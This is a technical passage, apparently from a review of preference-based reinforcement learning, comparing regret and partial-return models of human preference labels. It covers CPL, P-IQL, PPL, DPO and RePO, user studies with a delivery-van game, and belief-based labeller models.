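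Their remedy is to multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Making both segments more probable then lowers the loss, which favours policies that stick to actions in the dataset. Without this change, both policies in the three-action example have an average loss of 0.69. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that ignores the third action and 1.43 for the one that favours it. However, the modified loss no longer matches the regret model exactly, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to it.

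#### Tests on robot tasks

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, including opening a drawer and picking an object out of a bin. They collected behaviour from policies that succeeded about half the time and cut it into 64-step segments. A program that had learned to do the tasks perfectly estimated the regret of each segment, and these estimates determined the preference labels. The tests therefore measured how well CPL learns when labels follow regret, but could not show whether people's labels follow it.

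The main competitor, P-IQL, learns a reward function by assuming that preferences follow partial return, and then trains a policy on it. When the policies received the robot's state directly, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks with few comparisons per segment, and it did even better with many. When the policies received images instead, CPL won four tasks and tied a fifth with many comparisons, but the two methods were about equal with few. CPL also trained 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

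These results have not held up well with other labels. In 2025, Cho and colleagues reused the same recorded behaviour but used a simpler procedure to label preferences, which they say may have made the labels noisier. They also built datasets that mixed behaviour from better and worse policies. P-IQL had a higher success rate than CPL in 23 of 24 combinations of task and dataset. On the bin-picking task, with many comparisons and behaviour from a single kind of policy, P-IQL succeeded 62% of the time and CPL 23%. Even simple imitation of the preferred segments usually beat CPL. Cho and colleagues attribute CPL's poor results to its not accounting for which policy produced each segment. Noisier labels may also have hurt CPL more than P-IQL, and comparing these results with Hejna's cannot separate the two explanations.

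Hejna and colleagues also tried CPL on sets of 100 or 500 human preference labels, after training another model to supply additional labels. CPL outscored P-IQL on one simulated hopping task, 109 to 89, but scored lower on a simulated walking task, 48 to 72. The researchers suspect that the walking labels didn't follow regret, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

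### Mistaking advantage for reward

P-IQL succeeded in the MetaWorld experiments even though it assumes that labels follow partial return, and the labels there followed regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, by Knox and colleagues, offers an explanation.

One preference model compares sums of rewards and the other compares sums of optimal advantages, so the same procedure can fit either model to the labels. If the labels follow regret, the fitted values will approximate the optimal advantage even if the developer calls them rewards.

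If the learning is exact, the developer of the van ends up with "rewards" of 0 for the road, −3 for the coin, 0 for the only action at D, 0 for a delivery and −20 for a crash. The best available reward is 0 in every state, so the best return from every state is also 0. The value of an action therefore equals its own reward, and the van takes the road and delivers, as it should. The same argument works in any task, because the optimal advantage of the best action is always 0. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake preserves the set of optimal policies.

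The discount factor γ no longer matters either. The future is worth 0 however much the developer discounts it, so the van learns to take the road at any γ, not only above 0.5.

Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward can even speed up learning. It is equivalent to potential shaping with V* as the potential, so the agent learns immediately how good each action is in the long run. In 100 random grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, even when the advantages were estimated from preferences. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage worked better still, so the reinforcement learning step is unnecessary if the labels really follow regret.

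Like other shaped rewards, though, advantages can mislead the agent if the task changes, as when roadworks divert the road to D.

#### How errors matter

In practice the learned advantages contain errors, and an especially troublesome one is a constant added to every advantage. As with partial return, comparisons between segments of equal length cannot detect this constant. It does not affect an agent that picks the action with the highest advantage, but it may change the behavior of an agent that treats the advantages as rewards.

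In the grid task with a reward of −1 per step, the correct advantages are 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step directly away from it. If the learned advantages are 1.5 too high, they are +1.5 and −0.5. An agent that always picks the step with the higher advantage still walks to the goal. But an agent that maximises the total advantage over time can gain 1 by stepping towards the goal and back, and can repeat this forever.

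Knox and colleagues call a segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. If any loop's learned numbers add up to a positive total, an agent that treats those numbers as rewards will avoid finishing the task, at least without discounting. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish. Either tendency may be right or wrong for the task, so treating the numbers as rewards sometimes helps even though it is an error. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. In 75 runs, treating the numbers as rewards performed differently from picking the action with the highest number, and the highest loop total correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both approaches were close to optimal.

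One fix is to subtract each state's highest learned number from all of that state's numbers, so that the best action scores exactly 0. This removed every difference between the two approaches in the 90 grids. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it could change the optimal policies if the labels actually followed partial return. They prefer to extend some segments past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. Comparisons with these segments help determine the constant. The highest learned number in each state moved closer to 0, and agents that treated the numbers as rewards did much better. Some bias for or against finishing the task remained, and Knox and colleagues warn developers not to conclude that the partial-return model is safe.

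Both approaches are still in use. Lin and Brown (2026) note in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that a developer with regret-based labels can treat the learned advantage as a reward without changing the optimal policy. They choose CPL instead because it avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

### What this means for language models

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which developers train to give responses that score highly under a function fitted to labellers' preferences. If the score is a reward, the method treats a conversation as if γ were 0, which is the problem described earlier. If the labels follow regret, the score is an optimal advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct for any γ.

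Suppose a user asks a vague question, and the model can either guess what they mean or ask for clarification. A clarifying question contains no useful information by itself, but it leads to a better answer on the next turn. A labeller who judges by regret will prefer it for that reason, so the question's score already includes the later benefit. A model trained to maximise only the current response's score will still learn to ask. If the labeller judges only how useful each response is by itself, the model will learn to guess.

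In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) hypothesised that labellers give regret-based preferences and that engineers apply the regret model without realising it. This would explain why RLHF fine-tuning works so well despite its odd assumption about γ. But the algorithm is the same under both interpretations, so its success can't show which one is right.

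The interpretations lead to different algorithms when labellers compare stretches of conversation that each contain several responses. Knox notes that the partial-return model with γ = 0 would ignore every response after the first, while the regret model would include them all. Under the regret model, developers who want a reward function that accounts for more than the current turn would also need a different learning method. Knox and colleagues expect that the existing method would need considerable extension to handle something as complex as conversation.

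The popular method Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward function, as CPL does. Hejna and colleagues show that CPL with a reference policy reduces to DPO when each segment is a single response, both responses answer the same prompt, and nothing follows them. Regret and partial return agree in that case, so DPO's success doesn't favour either model.

Kim and colleagues have since developed a regret-based alternative called RePO, which adds to DPO's score a term for how the behaviour policy would continue. With a 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3, RePO won 60.1% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 44.5% for DPO. It solved 65.5% of problems on the MATH benchmark, against 56.7% for DPO. But KTO, a method based on people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, did better than RePO on both, with 63.9% and 67.4%. The preference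 data were also synthetic for the first benchmark and based on whether answers were correct for the second. The improvement over DPO is therefore weak evidence about how human labellers judge.

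## Whether people's preferences follow regret

The most direct evidence comes from a delivery game that Knox and colleagues built for their 2022 study. A van drives around a 10-by-10 grid, one cell at a time. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some cells also contain a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that costs 1. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the trip. Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but a coin at best cancels the cost of the move, so the van can't make money by circling.

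Regret and partial return often rank clips differently in this game. Suppose a coin is in the cell behind the van and only ordinary road lies between the van and its destination. In one three-step clip, the van goes back for the coin, leaves that cell and returns to it, for a partial return of 0 − 1 + 0 = −1. In another, it drives three cells towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. The partial-return model therefore scores the coin clip 2 higher. But the coin clip ends one cell farther from the destination than it began, so its regret is 2, while the direct route's regret is 0.

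### Who took part

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The instructions expressed every reward in dollars and said that the goal was to maximise the van's profit. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then made two trips on the map used in the study. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. For each pair, they could choose either clip, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

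They also excluded most of the participants: 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 had given 1,812 preferences. Some filtering makes sense, because someone who has misread the rules is judging by different rewards. But it also selects for the kind of competence that the regret model assumes.

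### How well the models fit

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues gave each one the true rewards and fitted only their overall scale (in effect, β). They fitted the scale on nine tenths of the preferences and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth. A model's loss is its average logarithmic penalty per label, so lower is better. The last column of the table shows how often a forecaster who was equally confident about every pair would have to be right to get the same loss.

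| Model | Loss | Equivalent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | right 50% of the time |
| Partial return | 0.620 | right 69% of the time |
| Regret | 0.573 | right 74% of the time |
| Freely weighted | 0.548 | right 76% of the time |

Regret predicts the preferences better than partial return does, but its loss of 0.573 is still a poor fit. A perfect forecaster would have a loss of 0, and the regret model's loss is only 17% lower than the loss from assigning each option a 50% chance.

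No model could have reached a loss of 0 on these data, though. The loss treats a "same" answer as half a vote for each clip, so the loss on such an answer is at least 0.69 under any model. People also make mistakes and disagree with each other, but the 1,812 preferences cover 1,245 different pairs, which is too few answers per pair to measure how much they do so. The researchers also chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them, and these may be harder to judge than ordinary pairs.

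The last row of the table shows that some of the remaining loss was avoidable. The freely weighted model has fitted weights for the partial return, the end value and the start value. Regret corresponds to weights of 1, 1 and −1, and partial return to 1, 0 and 0. The best fit was 1, 0.94 and −0.53. People apparently gave almost full weight to where a clip left the van, but only about half the weight that regret gives to how good its starting position was.

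Someone who judges this way gives an agent some credit for starting in a good position. In the junction example, delivering at R would score 9 − 0.53 × 9 = 4.2 and the only action at D would score 3 − 0.53 × 3 = 1.4, although both have a regret of 0.

Knox and colleagues also tested the influence of state values separately. They took pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return and checked whether people still favoured the clip in which the van's position improved more. People did, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 in the two sets of pairs suitable for the test. Occasional careless clicking does not seem to explain the poor fit, because allowing for a fixed share of random answers did not reduce any model's loss.

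### Learning rewards from the preferences

Developers care more about the goal a machine learns from preferences than about predicting the preferences themselves. Knox and colleagues therefore split the preferences into equal batches and used each model to learn a reward function from each batch. They then scored the resulting policies by the true rewards, on a scale where random driving scores 0, optimal driving scores 1 and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

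With batches of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same reward rules, and the regret model did at least as well as the partial return model at every batch size. The regret model's main practical advantage in this game is therefore that it needs fewer preferences.

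The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers ran a second round of data collection designed to help it. From the first round of 1,437 preferences, it learned rewards that led to a score of −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. The second round included pairs in which one clip ended the trip earlier than the other, and such pairs can show whether an extra step is good or bad. When the researchers removed only these pairs, the score fell back to −12.7.

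In one simulation by Knox and colleagues, a learner that assumed regret when the labels followed partial return did worse than a learner that assumed partial return when the labels followed regret. The regret model may therefore be more sensitive to labellers who depart from it. Knox and colleagues do not find this worrying, because people do not appear to follow partial return, but people do not follow regret very closely either.

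### Limits of the delivery game

The researchers could calculate the regret of every clip exactly because they had taught participants the reward function. Labellers usually judge by their own unwritten goals, whereas this study tests how people turn known rewards into preferences. The instruction to maximise the van's profit may also have encouraged participants to think about the rest of the trip, which would favour the regret model.

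The researchers deliberately made optimal driving hard to recognise, so participants could not always tell an optimal clip from a slightly worse one. The result is more impressive because the regret model did better even where one of its assumptions partly failed. But participants could see the whole map, and each clip lasted only three steps. Someone judging a robot's movements or part of a long conversation would find it much harder to work out the best action.

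The game also has no randomness, so its results support regret and the change in expected return equally.

### Steering people towards a model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's preferences fit the model. They steered some people towards regret and others towards partial return, and compared them with a control group. Most of their experiments used the same delivery game.

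The simplest intervention displayed the relevant number. One group saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score". Another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two figures used to calculate it, which were the best possible score from the start and the best still possible given the moves so far. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers. The control group judged the clips without them, although all three groups had seen both partial return and regret while learning the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, because calculating regret requires the reward function that a developer is trying to learn.

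They also trained people to do the calculation themselves. The regret group learned to work out the "biggest possible final score", the van's earnings so far plus the most it could still earn. Both clips in a pair started in the same place, so the clip with the higher figure had the lower regret. Participants practised the calculation, judged 12 practice pairs with feedback and learned which mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a clip just because the van had earned more so far. The partial-return group had similar training. In the real test, participants got no feedback but were still asked which path had the higher value of the quantity they had studied.

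The smallest intervention changed only the question. Instead of saying which path they preferred, people answered one of the questions described earlier, about immediate outcomes (for partial return) or decision-making (for regret).

In the table below, a label matches a model if someone who followed the model without error would give that label. The last column shows the result of a separate test of whether the Boltzmann version of the model fitted the steered group's labels better than the control group's.

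| Intervention | Model encouraged | People (steered, control) | Match, control | Match, steered | Better fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Show the numbers | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Train | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Train | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
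| Train, then change game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Train, then change game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| Change the question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

Training people and showing them the numbers both worked for either model, but changing the question worked only for partial return. However, these tests treat every label as independent evidence. In the smaller experiments, each group's 400 to 500 labels came from nine or ten people, and one person's labels are likely to resemble each other, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

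The researchers also excluded many people, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment they excluded nine of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may have helped people understand the game itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this cannot be the main explanation for their results, because a group that simply understood the rewards better should have fitted both models best, and no group did.

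Steering usually improved the learned reward functions as well. After partial-return training, however, the learned rewards were often poor even though the labels fitted the model well. The clips came from random driving and lacked some of the early endings needed to train this model. Adding 50 simulated labels for pairs with such endings improved the results.

The control groups are better evidence of how people judge without special training. In all four, regret matched more labels than partial return did. This repeats the 2022 result with new participants, although the two research teams overlap. Regret matched the fewest labels, 55.9%, in the experiment where the two clips often started in different places. It matched 69% to 73% in the other three, where the clips shared a start and people didn't have to compare starting positions. The shared start may explain the difference, but the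 researchers also recruited people and chose clips differently across the experiments.

### Why regret training did not transfer

Training people in the same game they will judge is of limited use to a developer, who needs labels for tasks whose reward function is unknown. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained people in the delivery game, then had them judge clips from a different game, in which a spaceship crosses asteroid fields to reach Earth. The new game had different rewards, which participants learned after their training.

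Partial-return training carried over to a second game, but regret training did not. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game was too tiring. In a survey afterwards, people with regret training reported more difficulty focusing than people with partial-return training, averaging 2.4 rather than 1.2 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They were also less confident that they could work out the quantity they had studied, with a rating of 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant.

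An average of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so the difficulty of the calculation may have mattered more than fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, since the control group already matched regret 73% of the time in the new game, and even people trained and tested in the same game reached only 75%. Oddly, the regret group's labels led to better learned rewards than the control group's, although they didn't fit the regret model any better.

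Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that teaching people to judge regret by intuition might work better, since untrained people already tend to do this. They have not yet tested the idea.

### Decisions or outcomes

The researchers used the version of the game with random tunnels, described earlier, to separate judgements of decisions from judgements of outcomes. Ten people answered the control question, ten answered the question about decision-making, and ten answered the question about which path they would prefer to start with. This last question targets the change in expected return.

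In the control group, the change in expected return matched 67.8% of the labels and regret matched 65.9%. The difference is about nine labels out of 500, far too few to show which model describes people better. The two models also make the same prediction when neither clip includes a tunnel, so only pairs with a tunnel in at least one clip can help distinguish them.

Neither new question significantly improved the fit of the model it was meant to favor. Asking about decision-making slightly improved the fit of the Boltzmann version of the regret model (p = 0.41), but the share of labels that matched regret fell to 61.2%. Asking which path people would prefer to start with raised the match with the change in expected return only to 69.4% (p = 0.88 for the improvement in fit). Contrary to its purpose, that question made the labels fit the regret model significantly better (p < 0.05 in the main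 text, p < 0.01 in the appendix).

The learned rewards were just as hard to interpret. The question about where to start led to better rewards under the change-in-expected-return model. The question about decision-making helped with larger batches of labels, but made no difference or did harm with smaller ones. It is therefore still unclear whether people naturally judge decisions or outcomes.

### Natural and trained judgement

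People's ability to learn the regret model is weak evidence that they follow it naturally. After training, about three quarters of people's labels matched whichever model they had studied, even though the two models often give opposite answers. If these matches showed how people naturally judge, the experiments would support both models. Evidence about natural judgement has to come from the control groups, and even they had been taught the rewards and had practised the game.

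The surveys offer a little more support for regret. After training in the delivery game, people taught the regret rule rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7, while people taught the partial-return rule rated theirs at 4.2. The gap was similar in the experiment that changed the game. Both groups had just been taught the rule they rated, so teaching alone cannot easily explain the difference.

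The experiments also show that a labeller's competence depends partly on the interface. Someone who could not estimate a clip's regret unaided may be able to after practising the game, seeing the relevant figures or comparing clips that start in the same place. It is therefore misleading to say that people can or cannot judge regret without specifying what help they had.

A developer may not mind whether people follow regret naturally. If the learning method assumes regret, it makes sense to train labellers to use it, as an organisation trains examiners to apply a marking scheme. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. In the delivery game this is easy to check, because the researchers chose the rewards. It is much harder when labellers bring their own goals, because there is no independent record of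 those goals to compare with the labels.

### Evidence from other groups

Few other research groups seem to have compared the two models directly on human labels. Some researchers have instead assumed that the 2022 result holds, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does when it simulates labels.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) includes a study in which five volunteers compared animations of simulated robots. The screen displayed each segment's total reward, which the volunteers could use when they were unsure. Even so, in one kind of comparison most of them preferred the segment with the lower total, because behaviour that earns high reward can still look clumsy or indirect. This is evidence against the partial-return model, but the study did not calculate regret. People may dislike clumsy movement because it wastes effort, which regret could capture,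 or because of how it looks, which regret would capture only if the reward function included appearance.

To support the regret model, Kim and colleagues cite psychological research by Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others showing that people imagine how events will unfold and compare what happened with what might have happened instead. This makes it plausible that people consider more than the rewards in a clip, but it does not show that they compare each action with the best one available. Kim and colleagues also point out that a preference between two unfinished clips can reverse if the person imagines a worse continuation. In a study of human labellers, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025) found that beliefs about an agent's abilities change people's preferences, an effect the standard regret model does not allow for.

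## Which policy the labeller measures an action against

The regret model gives the road a regret of 0 at J because it assumes that the van will deliver once it reaches R. If the van instead crashes there with probability ε, R is worth 9 − 20ε and the road 8 − 20ε, while the coin is still worth 5. Once ε exceeds 0.15, the coin is the better choice.

A labeller who compares one-step clips of the two turnings has to assume how the van will be driven after the clips end. A labeller who assumes perfect driving values the road at 3 more than the coin, while one who expects a crash on one visit in five values the coin at 1 more than the road. The second labeller may fully understand the rewards and the map but doubt that this van will follow the best policy.

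### Judging by what the agent will probably do

Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy that the labeller expects the agent to follow after training. In their belief-based model, an action's score is its advantage under the expected policy b:

A^b(s,a) = Q^b(s,a) − V^b(s)

Q^b(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following b, and V^b(s) is the expected return from following b from s. As in the regret model, the labeller adds up the scores in each segment and chooses between segments by Boltzmann choice. The two models are the same if b is optimal.

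If a labeller expects crashes on 20% of visits to R, they value the road at 4 and the coin at 5, so they prefer the coin with probability 0.73. Under the regret model, that probability is 0.047.

The change also affects clips that leave the labeller nothing to predict. An optimal advantage is never above 0, but a score measured against the labeller's expectations can be, because an agent can do better than expected. This labeller expected 5 on average at R, so a delivery scores +4 and a crash scores −16. The only action at D scores 0. The labeller therefore prefers the delivery to the action at D with probability 0.98, although both have a regret of 0.

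Dandekar and colleagues call a labeller's belief about the agent's behaviour ideal if, for a fixed set of clips to compare, the resulting labels lead to the best policy that training on those clips could produce. Nobody could calculate this belief in advance, and they offer it only as a reference point. The ideal belief need not be that the agent will behave optimally. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. If the trained car will imitate the cliff drive imperfectly, the labeller does better to prefer the longer road, even though the clip of the cliff road shows a faster drive with no mistakes.

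### A bound on the cost of a wrong expectation

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a labeller's wrong belief can lower the trained policy's expected return. Let δ be the difference between the labeller's value for one action in one state and the ideal belief's value for it. The policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1−γ). This bound is 10δ at γ = 0.9 and 100δ at γ = 0.99, and there is no bound at γ = 1, the default for Knox and colleagues.

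The theorem assumes one-step clips and a labeller whose labels always follow their own beliefs. It also assumes that the agent stores a separate choice for each state, and that training produces a deterministic policy that is consistent with every label.

Under these assumptions, the trained policy takes the action the labeller values most in each state, so an error about one action can change the policy in only one state. By the performance difference lemma, the resulting loss is at most 1/(1−γ) times the gap in value between the old action and the new one. According to the proof, this gap is at most δ.

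That last step doesn't follow from the definition of the ideal belief. To reverse the labeller's preference, δ must be at least as large as the gap between the two actions under the ideal belief. But the lemma uses the gap under the value function of the best trained policy. The two gaps are the same if the ideal belief equals that value function, but the definition only requires a belief that leads to the right labels.

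The van is a counterexample. At γ = 0.9 the coin is worth 4.7 and the road is worth 7.1 − 18ε. A labeller who expects crashes on 13.2% of visits to R values the road at 4.724 and prefers it to the coin. They also prefer deliveries to crashes, so the trained van takes the road and delivers. This is the best possible policy, so their belief is ideal by the definition. Another labeller expects crashes on 13.4% of visits, values the road at 4.688 and prefers the coin. The two beliefs differ by 0.036, so the loss should be at most 0.36, but it is 7.1 − 4.7 = 2.4.

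The proof requires only that the gap under the trained policy's value function be no larger than the gap under the ideal belief, which is a weaker condition than strict equality. If we measure the second labeller's error from the trained policy's value for the road, which is 7.1, then δ is 2.412 and the bound is about 24, so the theorem holds by a wide margin.

A more basic limitation is that the agent in the theorem does exactly what the labels teach it, so a labeller who expected optimal behaviour would already produce an optimal policy. The bound therefore does not cover agents that cannot carry out what they have learned, which are the agents that motivate the model. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to noisy labels and to several errors at once, but they study limited agents only by experiment.

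### Matching expectations to a clumsy agent

In that experiment, a simulated agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid that has a goal with a reward of 200 and two cliff cells with a reward of −200 each. The agent picks a random action on a fixed share of its moves, however well it learns. A simulated labeller assumes that the agent plays optimally except on some share of random moves, and this assumed share may be wrong. Dandekar and colleagues generated labels from the belief-based model and trained the agent by contrastive preference learning. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

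| Random moves the labeller expects | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the labeller accurately expected how often they would move at random. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which earned 3.11 when the labeller expected perfect play and 1.47 when the labeller's expectation was accurate. For the agent with 30% random moves, the accurate labeller's lead over the optimistic one was small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The clumsiest agent showed the clearest benefit, earning −7.36 with the accurate labeller and −8.45 with the optimistic one. Dandekar and colleagues explain that optimistic labels taught the clumsier agents to walk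 close to the cliffs, where they often fell off.

Averaged over all four agents, though, the return was −0.37 when the labeller always expected perfect play and −0.42 when the labeller always expected the agent's true rate of random moves. Returns also don't fall steadily as the labeller's expectation becomes less accurate. The agent with no random moves did better with a labeller who expected 50% random moves than with one who expected 30%. Something besides the labeller's beliefs seems to have affected these results, perhaps the training method.

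### The driving study

To test whether real labellers take an agent's abilities into account, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to judge videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the law and overtake a slower vehicle safely. Another first watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A control group watched neither video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. Overtaking is fine if the car can be trusted to get back into its lane. Participants read in the instructions that their answers would be used to improve the car, which encouraged them to think about how it might behave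 later.

After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly dropped a few to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only the answers people gave with extreme confidence, and averaged these for each person. People who had seen the bad driving favoured caution more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the bad driving would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for bad driving and p = 0.847 for good).

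A frightening video could make people more cautious by putting accidents on their minds, without changing their opinion of the car. To check this, the researchers asked people after the video which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4 rate how safe each answer made the car sound. Ratings were lower after the bad driving, which makes a change in beliefs likely but doesn't establish that it caused the change in preferences. The confidence filter is another weakness, because the videos may also have affected how confident people felt. Since nobody knew the participants' reward functions, the study could not test whether the belief-based model predicts choices better than the regret model does.

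Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limits and showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. They warn that a developer could steer labels by hiding the agent's failures, so the footage should be representative.

### Regret that depends on who was driving

In policy-labelled preference learning, or PPL, Cho and colleagues use the behaviour policy, the one that produced the clip. They define regret as

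V*(s) − Q^π(s,a)

where π is the behaviour policy. Knox and colleagues use the same word for V*(s) − Q*(s,a), and Cho and colleagues object that this treats every clip as the work of an optimal agent. To keep the two apart, let "action regret" still mean V* − Q*, and call the new quantity behaviour regret. It is larger by Q* − Q^π, which is whatever the behaviour policy will go on to lose after the action.

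The road has a behaviour regret of 8 − 4 = 4 for a driver who crashes on 20% of visits to R, and 0 for a careful driver. Clips of the two drivers turning the van onto the road may look identical, so a labeller who follows behaviour regret has to know who was driving. They also have to know the best possible policy, because V* is still in the formula.

Summing behaviour regret over a segment can count the same mistake more than once. If a driver always crashes at R, the road has a behaviour regret of 20 because the crash lies ahead, and the crash itself has another 20. The total is 40, although the trip earns only 20 less than the best one. Action regret is 0 for the road and 20 for the crash, for a total of 20.

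#### Likelihood mismatch

A learner that ignores the behaviour policy can draw the wrong conclusion if labellers take that policy into account. Suppose half the pairs of clips come from the careful driver and half from the driver who crashes on 20% of visits. A labeller who follows behaviour regret prefers the road with probability 0.953 when the careful driver made both clips, and with probability 0.27 when the other driver did. The labeller therefore prefers the road in 61% of all comparisons. A learner that attributes all the clips to an optimal driver will conclude that the road is better by only 0.45, when the true figure is 3. If the second driver crashed on half of visits, the labeller would prefer the road in only 48% of comparisons, and the learner would send the van for the coin.

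Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch. They add that in tasks with random outcomes, the learner may attribute the conflicting labels to chance in the environment when a difference between policies caused them.

The argument depends on labellers judging a clip by what its own driver would do next. If they label by action regret instead, they will give both drivers' clips the same labels, and the learning algorithm does not need to account for who was driving.

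#### The extra term

PPL builds on the maximum-entropy identity, which expresses the soft optimal advantage as α log π*(a|s). Cho and colleagues prove a companion result for the behaviour policy:

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = α × expected discounted sum of KL(π‖π*) over later states

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π*), measures how much π differs from π* in a given state. It is the average of log(π/π*) over the actions that π takes. Behaviour regret is therefore −α log π*(a|s) plus this sum.

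With α = 1, the optimal policy crashes at R about twice in a billion visits. For the driver who crashes on 20% of visits, the divergence at R is about 3.5. This is about 0.5 less than the loss of 4 found above, and the difference is the entropy bonus the driver receives for being unpredictable.

Training works as in contrastive preference learning, except that each segment's score includes the divergence term. Calculating this term exactly would require running the behaviour policy forward from every step, so Cho and colleagues use the rest of the segment as a single sample of what the policy does next. They also need the probability that the behaviour policy gave each action. If these probabilities are unknown, they treat the policy as certain to take the segment's actions. The extra term then counts the segment's later actions again and adds no information about which policy produced them.

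#### Results on robot tasks

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the six MetaWorld tasks that Hejna and colleagues had used for contrastive preference learning (CPL), but mainly with new datasets. Some came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and others mixed their data with data from policies that succeeded 20% of the time. P-IQL usually beat CPL on the new datasets. The table gives the success rate averaged over the six tasks.

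| Behaviour in the dataset | Comparisons | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | Many per clip | 50.9% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
| 50% success | One per clip | 51.1% | 68.7% | 71.7% |
| Mixed | Many per clip | 34.1% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Mixed | One per clip | 40.4% | 57.8% | 66.2% |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and P-IQL in 14. Its best results were on bin-picking, where it succeeded 83.8% of the time with mixed behaviour and one comparison per clip, against 48.0% for P-IQL and 18.0% for CPL. PPL did worse than P-IQL at opening a door with every dataset. It used about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

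Likelihood mismatch seems to explain only part of CPL's poor results. PPL leads CPL by about 17–21 percentage points even when all the clips come from similar policies, where mismatch should give it little advantage. Mixing behaviour raises the lead only to 23–26 points. The lead almost disappears on the datasets that Hejna and colleagues originally used for CPL, where PPL averaged 65.0% and CPL 64.0% with many comparisons, and 63.1% and 61.9% with few. Those datasets had cleaner labels and left out what the robot did after succeeding, and either difference could matter more than the behaviour policy.

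An experiment with made-up policy labels is better evidence for PPL. Pretending that each behaviour policy was certain of its actions reduced performance only slightly when the policies were similar, but substantially when they were mixed. Knowing the real policy therefore seems to help when policies vary.

None of this is evidence of how people judge clips, because a program supplied the labels, using value estimates from a policy that had mastered the tasks. Such labels presumably reflect what an expert would do next more than what the policy that produced the clip would do.

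### Regret for language models

Kim and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PPL, adapted behaviour regret to language models in June 2026. In their method, RePO, the state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the behaviour policy is the model that wrote the response. The optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward after subtracting a penalty for departing from a reference model. Apart from this penalty, regret has the same form as in PPL.

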